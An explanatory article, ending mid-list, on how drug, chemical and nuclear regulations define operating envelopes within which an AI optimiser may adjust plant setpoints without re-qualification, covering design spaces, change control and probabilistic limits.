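# Operating Envelopes That Let AI Adjust a Plant Without Re-Qualifying the Process

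## What must a plant prove again when a setting changes?

An operating envelope is a documented set of conditions within which a plant may change its settings without new approval. It matters in industries where a manufacturer must prove that a process works before selling the product, and may have to prove it again after changing the process. Medicines are the clearest example. A tablet with too little drug or a trace of a harmful by-product looks like any other tablet, and testing finished batches can miss it because a laboratory tests only a few samples and patients take the rest. Regulators therefore want evidence about the process as well as the product. *Process Validation* (2011), the US Food and Drug Administration's main guidance on the subject, starts from the principle that inspection and testing alone cannot adequately assure quality.

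That evidence applies only to the stated conditions. An AI system that calculates a better temperature every few minutes would propose changes far faster than any approval procedure could handle. To use such a system, a plant's operators have to know which changes require new proof.

### A reactor with a limit of 80 °C

In a hypothetical reactor, two chemicals combine to form the active ingredient of a medicine. The reactor is a stirred steel tank, heated or cooled by steam or cold water in a jacket. A warmer mixture reacts faster, but above 80 °C a side reaction produces an impurity that the later purification steps cannot reliably remove, so 80 °C is the process limit. The plant runs at a setpoint of 70 °C, the target value that its controller is set to maintain.

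Under the European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), the part of the EU manufacturing rules for medicines that covers this subject, the reactor's temperature is a critical process parameter because varying it affects the level of the impurity. That level is a critical quality attribute, a property that must stay within limits for the product to be safe and effective. Stirring speed might not be critical if trials showed that the product comes out the same at any speed the motor can reach. FDA prefers to treat criticality as a matter of degree, with tighter control where the risk is higher.

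Before the plant can sell anything, it needs two kinds of proof. One is qualification, which documents that the equipment works as intended. Engineers check the design against the written requirements, then check that the installed tank, pipes and instruments match the drawings and that the thermometers read correctly. They run the equipment at its upper and lower operating limits, then with production material or a substitute that behaves the same way.

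Validation is documented proof that the process reliably yields acceptable product. The plant makes batches under routine conditions, normally at full commercial size, and usually samples them more heavily than it will later. The European Commission generally accepts three consecutive batches as a minimum, though the manufacturer must justify the number it chooses. The FDA sets no number but asks for enough data to give statistical confidence within and between batches. Both regulators expect the plant to keep collecting evidence for as long as it makes the product.

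The legal force of these expectations varies. FDA treats validation as an enforceable requirement for both finished medicines and active ingredients, although its guidance on how to validate is not binding. Annex 15 is only optional guidance for active ingredients, such as the one the invented reactor makes, but that may change. *The Annex 15 Revision Is Coming*, a commentary on a European concept paper, describes a proposal to apply the annex to makers of chemical and biological active substances.

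Whether a new setting needs new evidence depends on what the plant has already tested. If its only record is three batches at 70 °C, it has not shown what happens at 72 °C, even if the change is likely to make no difference. If development work covered a range that includes both temperatures, the existing evidence still applies. FDA does not usually expect a manufacturer to explore the entire operating range at commercial scale when earlier design data provide the assurance, and the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)* (2025) takes a similar position. A plant can therefore establish a wider range at fairly low cost by running small-scale experiments during development, provided that it understands how the small vessel differs from the large one.

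### Change control

Change control is the formal procedure for assessing, approving and recording a change before anyone makes it. Suppose the production manager wants to run the reactor at 72 °C to shorten each batch, and the plant has no envelope that allows it. An engineer writes down the change and the reason for it. People from production, engineering and quality then work out whether it could affect the impurity level, the validation record, instrument calibration, the maintenance schedule or the terms of the licence. They decide what new evidence the change needs.

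When a plant changes an operating range or setpoint, FDA wants it to document the change, a well-justified rationale and an implementation plan. The quality unit, which has authority to approve procedures and approve or reject batches, must approve the change before it takes effect. Where appropriate, the plant checks afterwards whether the change worked.

When a setting changes, FDA says further design and qualification work "could be warranted", depending on how the change might affect the product. In the simplest case, specialists review existing data, conclude that a change of two degrees, for example, makes no difference to the impurity, and sign off on it. In the most demanding case, they ask for new laboratory studies and a new set of validation batches, and the plant may also have to notify the regulator before it goes ahead. Re-qualification means repeating all or part of the original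 proof, and for most changes the argument is about how much to repeat.

Even the light version takes people and time, and the engineer starts writing without knowing the outcome, so many plants have left their settings alone. FDA's *PAT* guidance (2004), which covers measuring materials during manufacture and adjusting the process to suit, described many manufacturing procedures as "treated as being frozen". FDA considered the industry's reluctance to innovate bad for public health. The rule behind the habit is still in force. Mullan, Dayton and Stauffer (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and the Validated State* that a qualified system should stay in its validated state unless the plant formally changes it through change control and requalification.

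Keeping a setting fixed has benefits besides avoiding paperwork. When every batch runs at 70 °C, a bad batch stands out, and investigators have one fewer cause to consider. Past results also remain a fair guide to the next batch.

### Why the process moves anyway

A fixed setpoint does not keep conditions constant, first because raw materials vary. FDA gave the example of a recipe in which operators blend a powder for ten minutes. Two deliveries of the powder can both meet the official specification, which generally covers chemical identity and purity, and still differ in particle size or shape. Ten minutes may then suit only one of them, and the product can fail even though everyone followed the recipe. In the reactor, a slightly less reactive delivery would leave more unreacted material at 70 °C than the validation batches did.

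Equipment wears and gets dirty. Deposits on the tank wall slow heat transfer from the jacket, so the contents take longer to warm up and spend longer at temperatures in between. The European Commission asks plants to assess the possibility of "small changes over time" when they re-qualify equipment, because no single change would trigger a review.

Sensor drift can change the process even when the setpoint stays fixed. If a thermometer starts to read two degrees low, the controller will hold the displayed temperature at 70 °C while the contents sit at 72 °C, and the record will show no change. Regular calibration limits this error but does not eliminate it, because the thermometer can drift between calibrations.

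FDA accepts that developers generally do not know the full range of raw-material variation when they design a process, and that new sources of variation are likely to appear once the process is running. It describes two remedies, which a plant may combine. The plant can reduce the variation in its inputs, for example by buying to a tighter specification, or it can adjust the process so that the output stays constant when the inputs vary.

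When a plant uses live measurements to adjust its process, FDA wants the design and qualification work to focus on the measuring system and the control loop that turns measurements into corrections. The plant still has to show that the process consistently delivers good product, but much of the evidence now concerns how well the corrections work, and less concerns one particular temperature. Regulators had begun to write the option of adjusting a process into their guidelines by 2007. According to BioPharm International, a draft international guideline that year contrasted a "fixed" manufacturing process with one "adjustable within design space", where the design space is a region of combined conditions that a regulator has approved.

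### Where an AI system fits

Most adjustments in a plant are already automatic, and they happen in layers. The basic controller repeatedly compares the measured temperature with the setpoint and opens the steam or cooling valve slightly to correct any difference. The valves move all day while the setpoint stays at 70 °C. Nobody opens a change-control file for these movements, because compensating for small disturbances is part of the process that the plant validated.

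Some plants run an optimiser above the basic controller. This software chooses the setpoint using wider information, such as the analysis of the latest delivery, the cost of steam or the time left in the shift. It works over minutes or hours, while the basic controller operates the valves.

The safety system has its own thermometer, logic and means of cutting off the heat, so a fault in the controller or the optimiser cannot disable it. In the invented reactor, it acts at some temperature above 80 °C to prevent a runaway reaction that could burst the tank. It protects people and equipment but not quality, because the batch has already passed the process limit by the time it acts.

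An AI system could in principle be used at several of these points. Nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, surveyed the options in December 2025 in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. Most of the agencies' examples are models that spot early signs of equipment trouble, predict maintenance or support an operator's decisions without directly controlling the process. The examples closest to control are small pre-trained models that run on local controllers, for tasks such as balancing loads or maintaining a known safe state. The agencies say that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety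 decisions" in plants that use operational technology.

An AI system meant to improve setpoints fits naturally in the optimiser's place, where it chooses the temperature and the basic controller holds it. If engineers disconnect the AI system, the controller can return to 70 °C, the temperature for which the plant has a validation record. This safe, already qualified way of running is the fallback state. CISA and ASD's ACSC want every AI-enabled process to have a way back to ordinary automation or manual operation.

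In an advisory arrangement, the AI system then displays a recommended setpoint, say 72 °C for this batch, and an operator decides whether to enter it. In a closed-loop arrangement, the system writes the setpoint to the controller itself. The agencies are much warier of closed-loop control because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise plants to limit AI control that has no human in the loop. Their guidance covers critical infrastructure in general and has no special standing in medicines regulation, but the same concern applies to making medicines.

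Having an operator approve the AI's recommendations is a weaker safeguard than it looks. An operator who has accepted two hundred good recommendations may well accept the next one without much thought, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode attention and manual skill. A batch made at 72 °C contains the same impurity whether an operator or a program chose the temperature, so the plant needs the same evidence that 72 °C is acceptable in both cases. A closed loop, in which the program changes the setpoint itself, also requires evidence on how often the setpoint may move, how far it may move in one step, and what happens when a measurement is wrong.

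### The setting, the limit and the model

People in a plant may describe quite different events as "the AI changed something". Three of them need different proof.

The AI system may move a setting within a range that the plant has already justified and approved. For example, if a delivery of raw material is slow to react, the system might raise the reactor's setpoint from 70 °C to 72 °C. If the range is part of an approved design space, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) does not count this move as a change. The plant records the move but has nothing to prove again, because it proved the whole range beforehand.

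Engineers may instead want to change the limits, for example by raising the highest permitted setpoint by two degrees after a year of good batches. This is the more serious change, even though the plant may run exactly as before on the day it is made, because the new limit permits every future batch to run under conditions that the old evidence may not cover. The European Commission requires written procedures for changes to a design space, just as it does for changes to equipment or materials. The plant must also compare the new limits with those in its licence.

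The plant may also change the model that chooses the settings. For example, the supplier may retrain the AI system on last year's batches and install the new version. The setpoint is still 70 °C and the limits are unchanged, but the system may respond differently to the same delivery of raw material. The EU rules on computerised systems, as quoted in *Change Control for Computerised Systems*, allow such a change only in a controlled manner and under a defined procedure. A proposed revision, reproduced in Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11*, is stricter. Under it, a significant change that may affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity should lead to re-qualification and validation.

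Mullan and colleagues go further and argue that a model that keeps evolving should not be part of a validated system. They would let AI help develop a method but would lock every parameter before validation begins. Their subject is inspection equipment, such as machines that test packages for leaks, and their argument is strong there because changing the model changes what counts as a pass. The argument is weaker for a model that picks setpoints, because other equipment enforces the limits whichever version is running. It still has some force, since a new version could keep every setpoint within the limits and yet run the plant mostly in the corner of the envelope where it has the least operating history.

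## When may a plant adjust settings without new approval?

A plant may adjust its settings without new approval if someone with authority has already approved limits for those settings and the adjustment stays inside them. Regulators of medicines, chemical plants and nuclear reactors all accept some version of this, but they differ on who approves the limits. A medicines plant's own quality unit must approve how the plant makes each batch, and the regulator must approve the process described in the product's licence.

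### What the quality unit approves

The plainest statement of the quality unit's role is in FDA's *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110* (2025), a draft guidance on the controls and tests that a plant applies while a batch is in progress. The number refers to a section of the US manufacturing rules for finished medicines. FDA wrote that "minor equipment and process adjustments do not typically need additional quality unit approval" if all of these conditions hold:

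1. The adjustments stay within limits that the plant set in advance and justified scientifically.
2. The quality unit has approved those limits in the master production and control record and in the control strategy.
3. The quality unit reviews the production data before it approves or rejects the batch.

The master production and control record is the approved recipe the plant uses to prepare each batch's record. The control strategy is the full set of planned controls, from raw-material checks to final tests, that keeps the process producing what it should.

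Suppose a tablet press starts to make slightly light tablets because the powder has become less dense, and the press deepens its fill to compensate. If the new depth is within a range the quality unit has already approved, the correction needs no further authorisation. The unit sees the correction later in the batch data and can still reject the batch.

With an AI system, the review may take more work than the approval. A system that adjusts the press every two minutes makes 240 adjustments in an eight-hour shift, and FDA does not prescribe how a reviewer should handle that many. A plant would probably need a report that lists every adjustment and flags the unusual ones, and the plant would have to show that the report finds them.

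FDA does not define "minor" either, and "typically" allows exceptions. A jump from one end of a wide range to the other stays within the limits but may not be minor. The plant can settle this with an adjustment rule that states in advance how far, how fast and how often a setting may move. The quality unit then approves the size of the steps along with the limits.

Even when a plant may adjust settings without new approval, the regulation requires it to test materials during production, for example at the start or end of a significant phase, and requires its quality unit to approve or reject them. The manufacturer decides which phases are significant, and FDA judges those decisions when it assesses the application and inspects the plant. FDA does not currently accept a process model alone in place of these checks.

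The guidance is still a draft. FDA's web page for it is marked "Not for implementation", and no final version appears in FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, a list with entries from January to 20 October 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, but it would show plants how FDA interprets the rules that are. That interpretation is not new, since for this passage FDA cites the regulation and the explanation it published with the rules in 1978.

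The guidance does not cover active ingredients, which is a more practical obstacle for some plants. The hypothetical reactor makes an active ingredient, so its owner could copy the arrangement but not cite the guidance as authority for it.

### Moving within a design space

The second permission concerns the licence and comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines that each regulator then issues locally. Under ICH Q8, "Working within the design space is not considered as a change." The company proposes the space and the regulator assesses it. Leaving the space is a change, and the European Medicines Agency would normally expect this to start a formal procedure for changing an approved product. Q8 covers finished medicines, and a companion guideline, ICH Q11, applies the design space concept to active ingredients.

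A move within the design space still needs internal control. Under Q10, the ICH guideline on quality systems that FDA issued in 2009, such a move is not a change "from a regulatory filing perspective", but the company should evaluate all changes through its own change management system. FDA's *Q8, Q9, and Q10 Questions and Answers (R5)* (2026) likewise says inspectors should verify that "movement within the Design Space is managed within the company's change system".

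Read strictly, these passages could defeat the purpose of an envelope, because a committee would have to evaluate every two-degree adjustment. Other ICH texts support a more workable reading. FDA's *Q8, Q9, & Q10 Questions and Answers Appendix* (2012) lets each company decide how to record movements within the space under its quality system. It also lists "feedback controls to adjust parameters during processing" as one way to implement a design space, and such controls could not operate if every correction required a meeting first. Under Q10, effort should also be proportionate to risk.

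It makes sense to evaluate the adjustment rule, its limits and the software that applies it once through the change system, then record each adjustment made under the rule. ICH does not spell this out, so a company would do well to write it into its procedures before an inspector asks. If the plant uses a mathematical expression to determine a process parameter, FDA expects the batch record to include the input values as well as the calculated result. For the reactor, that would mean storing the raw-material analysis that led the AI system to choose 72 °C.

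A plant also has to know whether it has a design space. Many plants instead have proven acceptable ranges, each of which covers one parameter while the others stay constant. FDA accepts these ranges but does not treat a collection of them as a design space, because experiments on one parameter at a time can miss interactions between parameters. For example, the reactor's owner might have tested a range of temperatures at the normal reaction time, and a range of times at the normal temperature. An AI system that raised both within their ranges would run the reactor at a combination nobody had tested. With only this evidence, the plant should let the system adjust one of the two settings and hold the other at its normal value.

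No regulator requires a design space, and an older product can acquire one later. If a plant has always held its settings within narrow ranges, however, its production records may contain too little evidence about what happens outside them, and FDA may want new experiments. Where the evidence exists, a design space can cover the proportions of a medicine's inactive ingredients as well as machine settings. The company may then adjust those proportions to suit the properties of each delivery of material, again without a submission.

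### Established conditions

A licence application contains far more detail than the regulator needs to control. It may describe the make of a blender, a typical mixing speed and the reasons for choosing them. Without a clear distinction between commitments and background information, a company cannot be sure which details it may change without new approval.

Under ICH Q12, the guideline on managing changes after approval, a company must report any change to "established conditions" and handles other changes within its own quality system. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, defines established conditions as legally binding information considered necessary to assure product quality. According to A3P's *ICH Q12 implementation*, applications have always had to contain such commitments, under names such as "registered details". Q12 adds a way to argue about which details should count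 as established conditions.

Whether a plant may adjust a setting without new approval depends on what the company knows about the process. EMA's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations for pharmaceutical product lifecycle* (2020) gives an example in which, in effect, three companies blend the same powder but have different amounts of evidence about the process. A company that has studied little beyond 20 revolutions per minute for 20 minutes has those two values as established conditions and must notify the regulator if it changes either. A company that has studied the two settings together has a design space of 10 to 20 revolutions per minute and 15 to 25 minutes, and can adjust them anywhere within that space without reporting the change.

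In the third version, an online analyser uses near-infrared light to confirm during mixing that the powder is uniform. Speed and time are then no longer established conditions, although both remain critical process parameters. The plant instead commits to the analyser's method and the required uniformity.

A setting can therefore be critical to quality and still be changed without a report, provided that something else in the licence assures the result. This means the designers of an AI system cannot use a list of critical parameters to determine which settings they may let it adjust. They need the list of established conditions, and they need to know whether each one commits the plant to a single value or a range.

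ICH describes these as mock examples and warns companies not to use them as templates. The effect of Q12 also varies by region, since local law determines how a company must report a change. If a company sells one medicine in several countries, its AI system may be allowed to change a setting freely for one market but not for another. Unless the company makes separate batches for those markets, it has to stay within the limits that all of its licences allow.

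### Chemical plants

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals and is meant to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases. It covers processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable liquid in one place. Drug makers often use flammable solvents, so the invented reactor could fall under the standard too.

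The employer must document safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and must evaluate the consequences of deviating from them. The written operating procedures must state these limits and the steps for avoiding or correcting a deviation. OSHA does not approve the limits in advance, but it inspects plants and can penalise an employer whose limits have no sound basis.

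Management of change is the chemical industry's counterpart to change control. OSHA requires it for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process. Replacements in kind, such as a new pump that meets the same design specification as the old one, are exempt. Before any other change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, which procedures need rewriting, how long the change will last and who must authorise it.

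The binding part of the standard does not expressly exempt setpoint changes within the limits. OSHA provides that exemption in an appendix it labels non-mandatory. The appendix explains that operators need flexibility to keep the process safe within the established parameters, and that operation outside them requires review and approval through management of change. The permission therefore comes from guidance, much as it does in FDA's draft.

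Whether an adjustment follows a plant's procedure depends on how the procedure is worded. If the reactor's procedure gives a permitted range that includes 72 °C, an operator who raises the temperature from 70 °C to 72 °C is following it. If it only tells the operator to hold 70 °C, the same change departs from the procedure, even if the safe upper limit is 95 °C.

### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) controls the limits much more closely. Under 10 CFR 50.36, every operating licence for a power reactor includes technical specifications. The applicant derives these from the plant's safety analysis, and the NRC approves them. Some set safety limits on process variables to protect the physical barriers that contain radioactive material. Others set the points at which automatic protection must act, the minimum equipment that must be working, and the tests that show it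 works. Operators may adjust the plant within these specifications under approved procedures, but the plant's owner needs a licence amendment to change a specification.

The companion rule, 10 CFR 50.59, concerns changes to the plant itself. Its owner may alter the equipment or procedures described in the safety analysis report, or run a test that the report does not describe, without prior approval from the NRC. The change must leave the technical specifications as they are, and it must also pass eight tests. Four of these rule out a more than minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the owner has already analysed. The others rule out:

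- a new type of accident
- a malfunction with a new kind of result
- a breach or alteration of the design limit for a barrier
- a departure from the report's methods of calculation.

The owner must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years.

Routine adjustments do not go through this evaluation each time because the procedures already provide for them. Before installing an AI optimiser, an owner would have to consider 50.59, because the software might alter equipment or procedures that the report describes. These details are worth checking against the current text, since in May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within eighteen months.

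Medicines rules have no close equivalent to the eight tests. A drug company works out whether a change affects an established condition, and then what it must report. A nuclear plant's owner must ask whether the change makes the safety analysis less accurate, even if it changes none of the numbers in the licence. That question is also useful for new AI software in any industry.

### What the rules share

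All of these regulators want the limits to be set before anyone uses them, with a written technical basis and approval from someone other than the person or program making the adjustment. An operator may choose 72 °C, but cannot decide during the shift that 82 °C is now acceptable. Each regime has a separate procedure for settings outside the limits.

| Rule | What the limits protect | Who approves them | What happens to a move inside them |
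|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on 21 CFR 211.110 | Product quality | The plant's quality unit | The quality unit reviews the data before deciding on the batch |
| ICH Q8 design space | Product quality | The medicines regulator | The company manages it internally and files nothing |
| OSHA 29 CFR 1910.119 | Workers, from fires, explosions and toxic releases | The employer | Operators follow the written procedures |
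| NRC 10 CFR 50.36 | The public, from a release of radioactivity | The NRC, as part of the licence | Operators follow approved procedures |

Because the rules have different purposes, permission under one does not imply permission under another. At 85 °C the reactor could be well within its safe limits under the OSHA standard while making a batch that the quality unit must reject. Conversely, a lower temperature might be harmless to the product but let unreacted chemicals build up in the tank, where they could later react all at once. The range given to an AI system has to satisfy every rule that applies, so the quality unit and the safety engineers both need to see it.

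Who can change a safe limit may also depend on which rules apply. An employer covered only by OSHA can widen the limit after its own review. A drug company that has registered the same limit may need a regulator's approval first, and the owner of a nuclear plant always does if the limit is a technical specification.

### Does it matter that an AI system makes the move?

None of the permissions depends on whether a person or an AI system chooses the setting. FDA's three conditions apply to "process monitoring and control decisions", regardless of who makes them. Q8 concerns where the process is operating. OSHA and the NRC set limits on temperatures, pressures and equipment. In an ICH example, a software model adjusts the inputs to an antibody-producing cell culture in real time, using measurements of the output. EMA's version of Q12 does not treat those inputs as established conditions.

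The other texts don't mention AI, and their silence is weaker support for letting it adjust settings. Their drafters mostly had human operators and conventional controllers in mind, and did not consider a system whose designers may be unable to explain a particular choice. The permissions also cover only the adjustments themselves. Putting an AI system in charge of the setpoint changes the plant's equipment and procedures, so the plant has to take the installation through change control or management of change even if no later adjustment needs new approval.

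Some related rules do distinguish people from machines. In US medicines plants, 21 CFR 211.68 requires controls on computer systems so that only authorised personnel can change the master production and control record. Since FDA wants the limits in that record, an AI system may work within them but may not rewrite them. A plant can automate an adjustment, but under 21 CFR 211.188, when automated equipment performs a significant step, the batch record must identify the person who checked it.

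The nuclear rule is stricter. Under 10 CFR 50.54, only a licensed operator may manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's power, and nobody may use other equipment that could affect it without the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Conventional automatic controls run under such an operator's supervision. A plant owner who wanted an AI system to change reactor power by itself would have to reconcile that plan with this rule, even if every value stayed within the technical specifications.

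In Europe, the draft Annex 22 to the medicines manufacturing rules would regulate AI models directly, including whether they may keep learning during use. FDA may also issue guidance. *FDA Guidance Plans for 2026* lists a planned document on quality considerations for AI and machine learning in drug manufacturing. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that FDA's drug centre had added another in July, on assuring the quality of AI-based software used in manufacturing and clinical investigations. The centre is not bound by its plans, and neither document had appeared on FDA's list of new guidance by 20 October.

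## How are the limits and the adjustment rules worked out?

Small-scale experiments during development show which settings matter and where the product starts to fail. Engineers then set the operating limits some distance short of that point, because instruments and controllers are not perfectly accurate. Engineers also write rules for how a setting may move between the limits, since an AI system can make a product worse without leaving the approved range.

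### Designed experiments

In a designed experiment, engineers vary several settings together according to a plan that lets them separate the effect of each setting from the effect of the combination. The smallest useful plan for the reactor combines two temperatures with two reaction times, which makes four runs. Suppose the longer time adds 0.1 percentage points of impurity at the lower temperature and 0.4 at the higher one. Temperature and time then interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of the other. An engineer who had tested time only at the lower temperature would greatly underestimate the impurity in a long, hot batch.

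Only some pairs of settings interact. In an example from FDA's version of Q8, a drying step forms an unwanted breakdown product, and the amount depends on the combination of temperature and initial moisture, while particle size interacts with neither.

Testing every combination of settings soon becomes too expensive. With two levels of each setting, five settings need 32 runs and ten need 1,024. Companies therefore start with a risk assessment that ranks the settings, then test together the ones most likely to affect quality. The European Medicines Agency does not expect a study of every interaction, but the company has to justify which ones it studies by the risks and by how much flexibility it wants, so it is worth deciding early what an AI system might one day adjust. The system should not adjust any setting that nobody varied during development.

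The team then fits an equation to the results. According to the trade site Process Development Forum, such equations typically include main effects, interactions and quadratic terms. For the reactor, with temperature T and time t, that would give:

impurity = b₀ + b₁T + b₂t + b₁₂Tt + b₁₁T² + b₂₂t²

The experiments supply the values of the coefficients. The b₁₂ term represents the interaction, and the squared terms let the line curve, which is necessary if impurity rises slowly at first and then steeply. If the chemists suspect a curve, they need to test at least three temperatures, because two cannot show it.

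FDA suggests that companies report why they chose the variables and ranges, which settings they held constant, and the power of the design, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Without the power, a reader cannot tell whether "no effect" means the setting is harmless or the experiment was too small. Sixteen careful runs on one good delivery of raw material are weak evidence of how the process will behave with the next, so FDA also asks for any evidence that variation in raw materials would affect the predictions.

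The experiments may not find the edge of failure, the point beyond which the product no longer meets its specification. Q8 describes finding it as helpful but not essential, while BioPharm International's *Evaluating design margin edge failure and process capability* recommends that companies include it in their submissions. The stricter advice suits a plant that intends to use an AI optimiser, because software that looks for faster batches or cheaper steam will often run the process close to a limit. The plant's operators should know whether failure begins one degree beyond that limit or ten.

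### Why separate ranges do not make a design space

In the European Medicines Agency's blender example, the company with a design space had studied speed and time together, so it could use any combination of speeds from 10 to 20 revolutions per minute and times from 15 to 25 minutes.

Suppose a different powder needs at least 180 revolutions to mix evenly and starts to separate again above 450 (both numbers are invented). An engineer starts from 15 revolutions per minute and 20 minutes, and varies one setting at a time over the same ranges. Every test passes, but the powder would fail at two corners of the rectangle, where speed and time are both at their lowest or both at their highest.

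| Speed (rpm) | Time (minutes) | Total revolutions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | Pass |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | Pass |
| 15 | 15 | 225 | Pass |
| 15 | 25 | 375 | Pass |
| 10 | 15 | 150 | Fail: not mixed enough |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | Fail: separated |

Each of the engineer's proven acceptable ranges is correct when the other parameter is held constant. But an AI system designed to save time and electricity would tend to combine short runs with low speed, which gives 150 revolutions.

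One remedy is to approve a rule relating speed and time. The plant may choose any combination in the rectangle whose product is between 180 and 450, which keeps about 95% of the rectangle's area. The other remedy is to approve a smaller rectangle, such as 12 to 18 revolutions per minute for 15 to 25 minutes, within which the product runs from 180 to 450. This keeps only 60% of the original area, but an operator can follow it without a calculator.

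Q8 gives the same choice in an example about how fast a tablet dissolves. The curved boundary lets the second parameter go up to 1.5 when the first is at 46, while the rectangle never lets it exceed 1.1. FDA notes that a company may still prefer the rectangle because it is simpler to operate. *A Method for Finding a Design Space as Linear Combinations* (2023) proposes finding a large rectangle by numerical optimisation, since the usual method of checking a grid of points can miss usable space between them. The rectangle's simplicity matters less for an AI system, because a program can check a multiplication as easily as a range.

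Limits can also change during a batch. Another Q8 example sets upper and lower curves for the moisture in a drying powder, hour by hour, because powder that stays too wet forms excessive impurity and powder that dries too fast wears into fine particles. A design space can also cover several steps. If a drug slowly breaks down in solution before freeze-drying, the company may set one allowance for the total breakdown. An AI system could then allow more breakdown in one step, which would leave less of the allowance for the next.

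### How likely is a batch to pass?

A real plant would have to estimate the blender's thresholds from a limited number of trials. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 revolutions for the lower estimate and 20 for the upper one. A batch that gets 450 revolutions, the upper estimate, then has an even chance of failing, because the true threshold is as likely to be below the estimate as above it. For a 95% chance of passing, the plant has to stay between about 197 and 417 revolutions. If it keeps the full range of times, the permitted speeds shrink from 12–18 to about 13.2–16.6 revolutions per minute.

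A probabilistic design space applies this reasoning to every quality attribute at once. It contains all the settings d at which the probability of meeting every specification together is at least some chosen value α, such as 95%:

D = {d : P(all quality attributes within specification at d) ≥ α}

A product with five independent requirements and a 95% chance of meeting each has only a 77% chance of meeting all five together.

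Many companies have used a cruder method. They map the settings where the average result for each attribute passes, then take the overlap. Pharma Manufacturing's *What Your ICH Q8 Design Space Needs* (2010) argues that this makes the space too large, because individual batches vary around the average. It describes an early study of an active ingredient, with four adjustable settings and four quality requirements, in which even the best settings gave only about a 60–70% chance of meeting all four requirements. Further analysis indicated that a larger experiment and 30% less process variation would raise the chance to 95% or more. A company in that position does not yet have an envelope within which an AI system could adjust the process.

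The standard calculation has four steps:

1. Fit a model to the experiments and describe the uncertainty in its coefficients as a probability distribution. Bayesian statistics does this directly. Another method, bootstrapping, generates thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted model and refits the coefficients to each.
2. Draw many possible sets of coefficients, along with random variation between batches and in raw materials.
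3. Run the model at one combination of settings with every draw, and count the fraction of runs in which all attributes pass.
4. Repeat this at other settings and keep those where the fraction is at least α.

The number of model runs is the number of combinations of settings multiplied by the number of draws, which can be very large. In *Bayesian Approach to Probabilistic Design Space Characterization*, Kusumo, Gomoescu and colleagues (2020) concentrated most of the computing in the region of interest by repeatedly replacing the least reliable point in a set with a better one. For a reaction with four adjustable settings, including temperature and batch time, this still took 14 million model runs and about four and a half days on one processor core. Ignoring the uncertainty cut the time to under seven minutes, but some combinations in the resulting "design space" had only a 10–20% chance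 of success.

A newer method needs far fewer runs. In *Probabilistic design spaces from small DoEs*, Overgaard, Papadakis and colleagues (2026) searched directly for the boundary instead of mapping the probability everywhere. They applied the method to a step in making a peptide medicine at Novo Nordisk, with pH and temperature as the settings. They ran the model 210 times and found that the largest rectangle inside the boundary stopped changing after 13 laboratory experiments, compared with 18 in the conventional plan. They required each of two attributes to have a 97.5% chance of passing, which guarantees at least a 95% chance that both pass.

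Their results also show that centring the rectangle on the best yield leaves less room for adjustment. The largest rectangle had an area of about 4.6, in pH units times degrees, while the largest one centred on the best yield had an area of only 1.8, because that point was closer to an edge.

All these probabilities depend on the model. Kusumo and colleagues assume that its equations have the right form, or that uncertain coefficients can make up for any error in the form. If the equations omit a side reaction, requiring a probability of 99% instead of 95% may not help, because both figures are calculated from the same equations. Kusumo and colleagues suggest comparing several candidate models. Overgaard and colleagues checked their boundary against a second calculation with the same model, which tests their method but not whether the model describes the chemistry correctly.

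In the blender example, the 95% means there is a 5% chance that the true threshold is lower than 417 revolutions, in which case every batch made at 417 will fail. It does not mean that 95 batches in every 100 will pass. A plant should therefore watch its first batches near a boundary closely. ICH leaves it to the company to argue how much assurance is enough.

### Scaling up

Most of the experiments take place in vessels much smaller than the production tank. FDA accepts a design space developed at any scale if the company justifies applying it to the full-size process. If one design space is meant to cover several vessel sizes, FDA wants limits on quantities that do not depend on size. For a product that rough stirring can damage, this could mean limiting shear rate instead of stirrer speed, because a larger stirrer's blade tips move faster at the same rpm.

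A large tank heats differently from a laboratory flask, even when the target temperature is the same. If a vessel is made ten times larger in every dimension, its volume grows a thousandfold but its wall area only a hundredfold, so each litre has a tenth of the heated surface. The larger vessel warms up more slowly, and liquid next to the wall may be hotter than the thermometer shows. If the flask tests set a limit of 80 °C, the team has to check that the hottest liquid in the production tank stays within it.

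FDA expects the company to verify the design space before commercial production, concentrating on the quality attributes that depend on scale. Verification is separate from validation, although a plant may be able to do some of the verification during the validation batches. Those batches do not need to reach the outer limits if development work explored the space well enough.

So the reactor's owner could validate the process at 70 °C and hold an approved range that extends several degrees higher, to temperatures at which nobody has made a full-size batch. Human operators might not run at those temperatures for years, but an AI optimiser could in its first week. FDA's 2012 questions and answers give "movements to commercially unverified areas of design space" as an example of a remaining risk that the company should identify and manage. The company could manage this risk by opening the range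 to the AI system in stages and taking extra samples the first time it uses each new part.

### The guard band below 80 °C

The contents of a reactor set to 80 °C will sometimes be hotter than that. The guard band is the margin between the highest permitted operating value and the true process limit. FDA notes that a process running near the edge of its design space is more likely to stray outside it because of ordinary process variation.

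Suppose calibration records and heating trials show that:

- the thermometer can read up to 1.0 °C too low
- the temperature can overshoot the setpoint by up to 1.5 °C after a change
- the thermometer can drift by a further 0.5 °C between calibrations.

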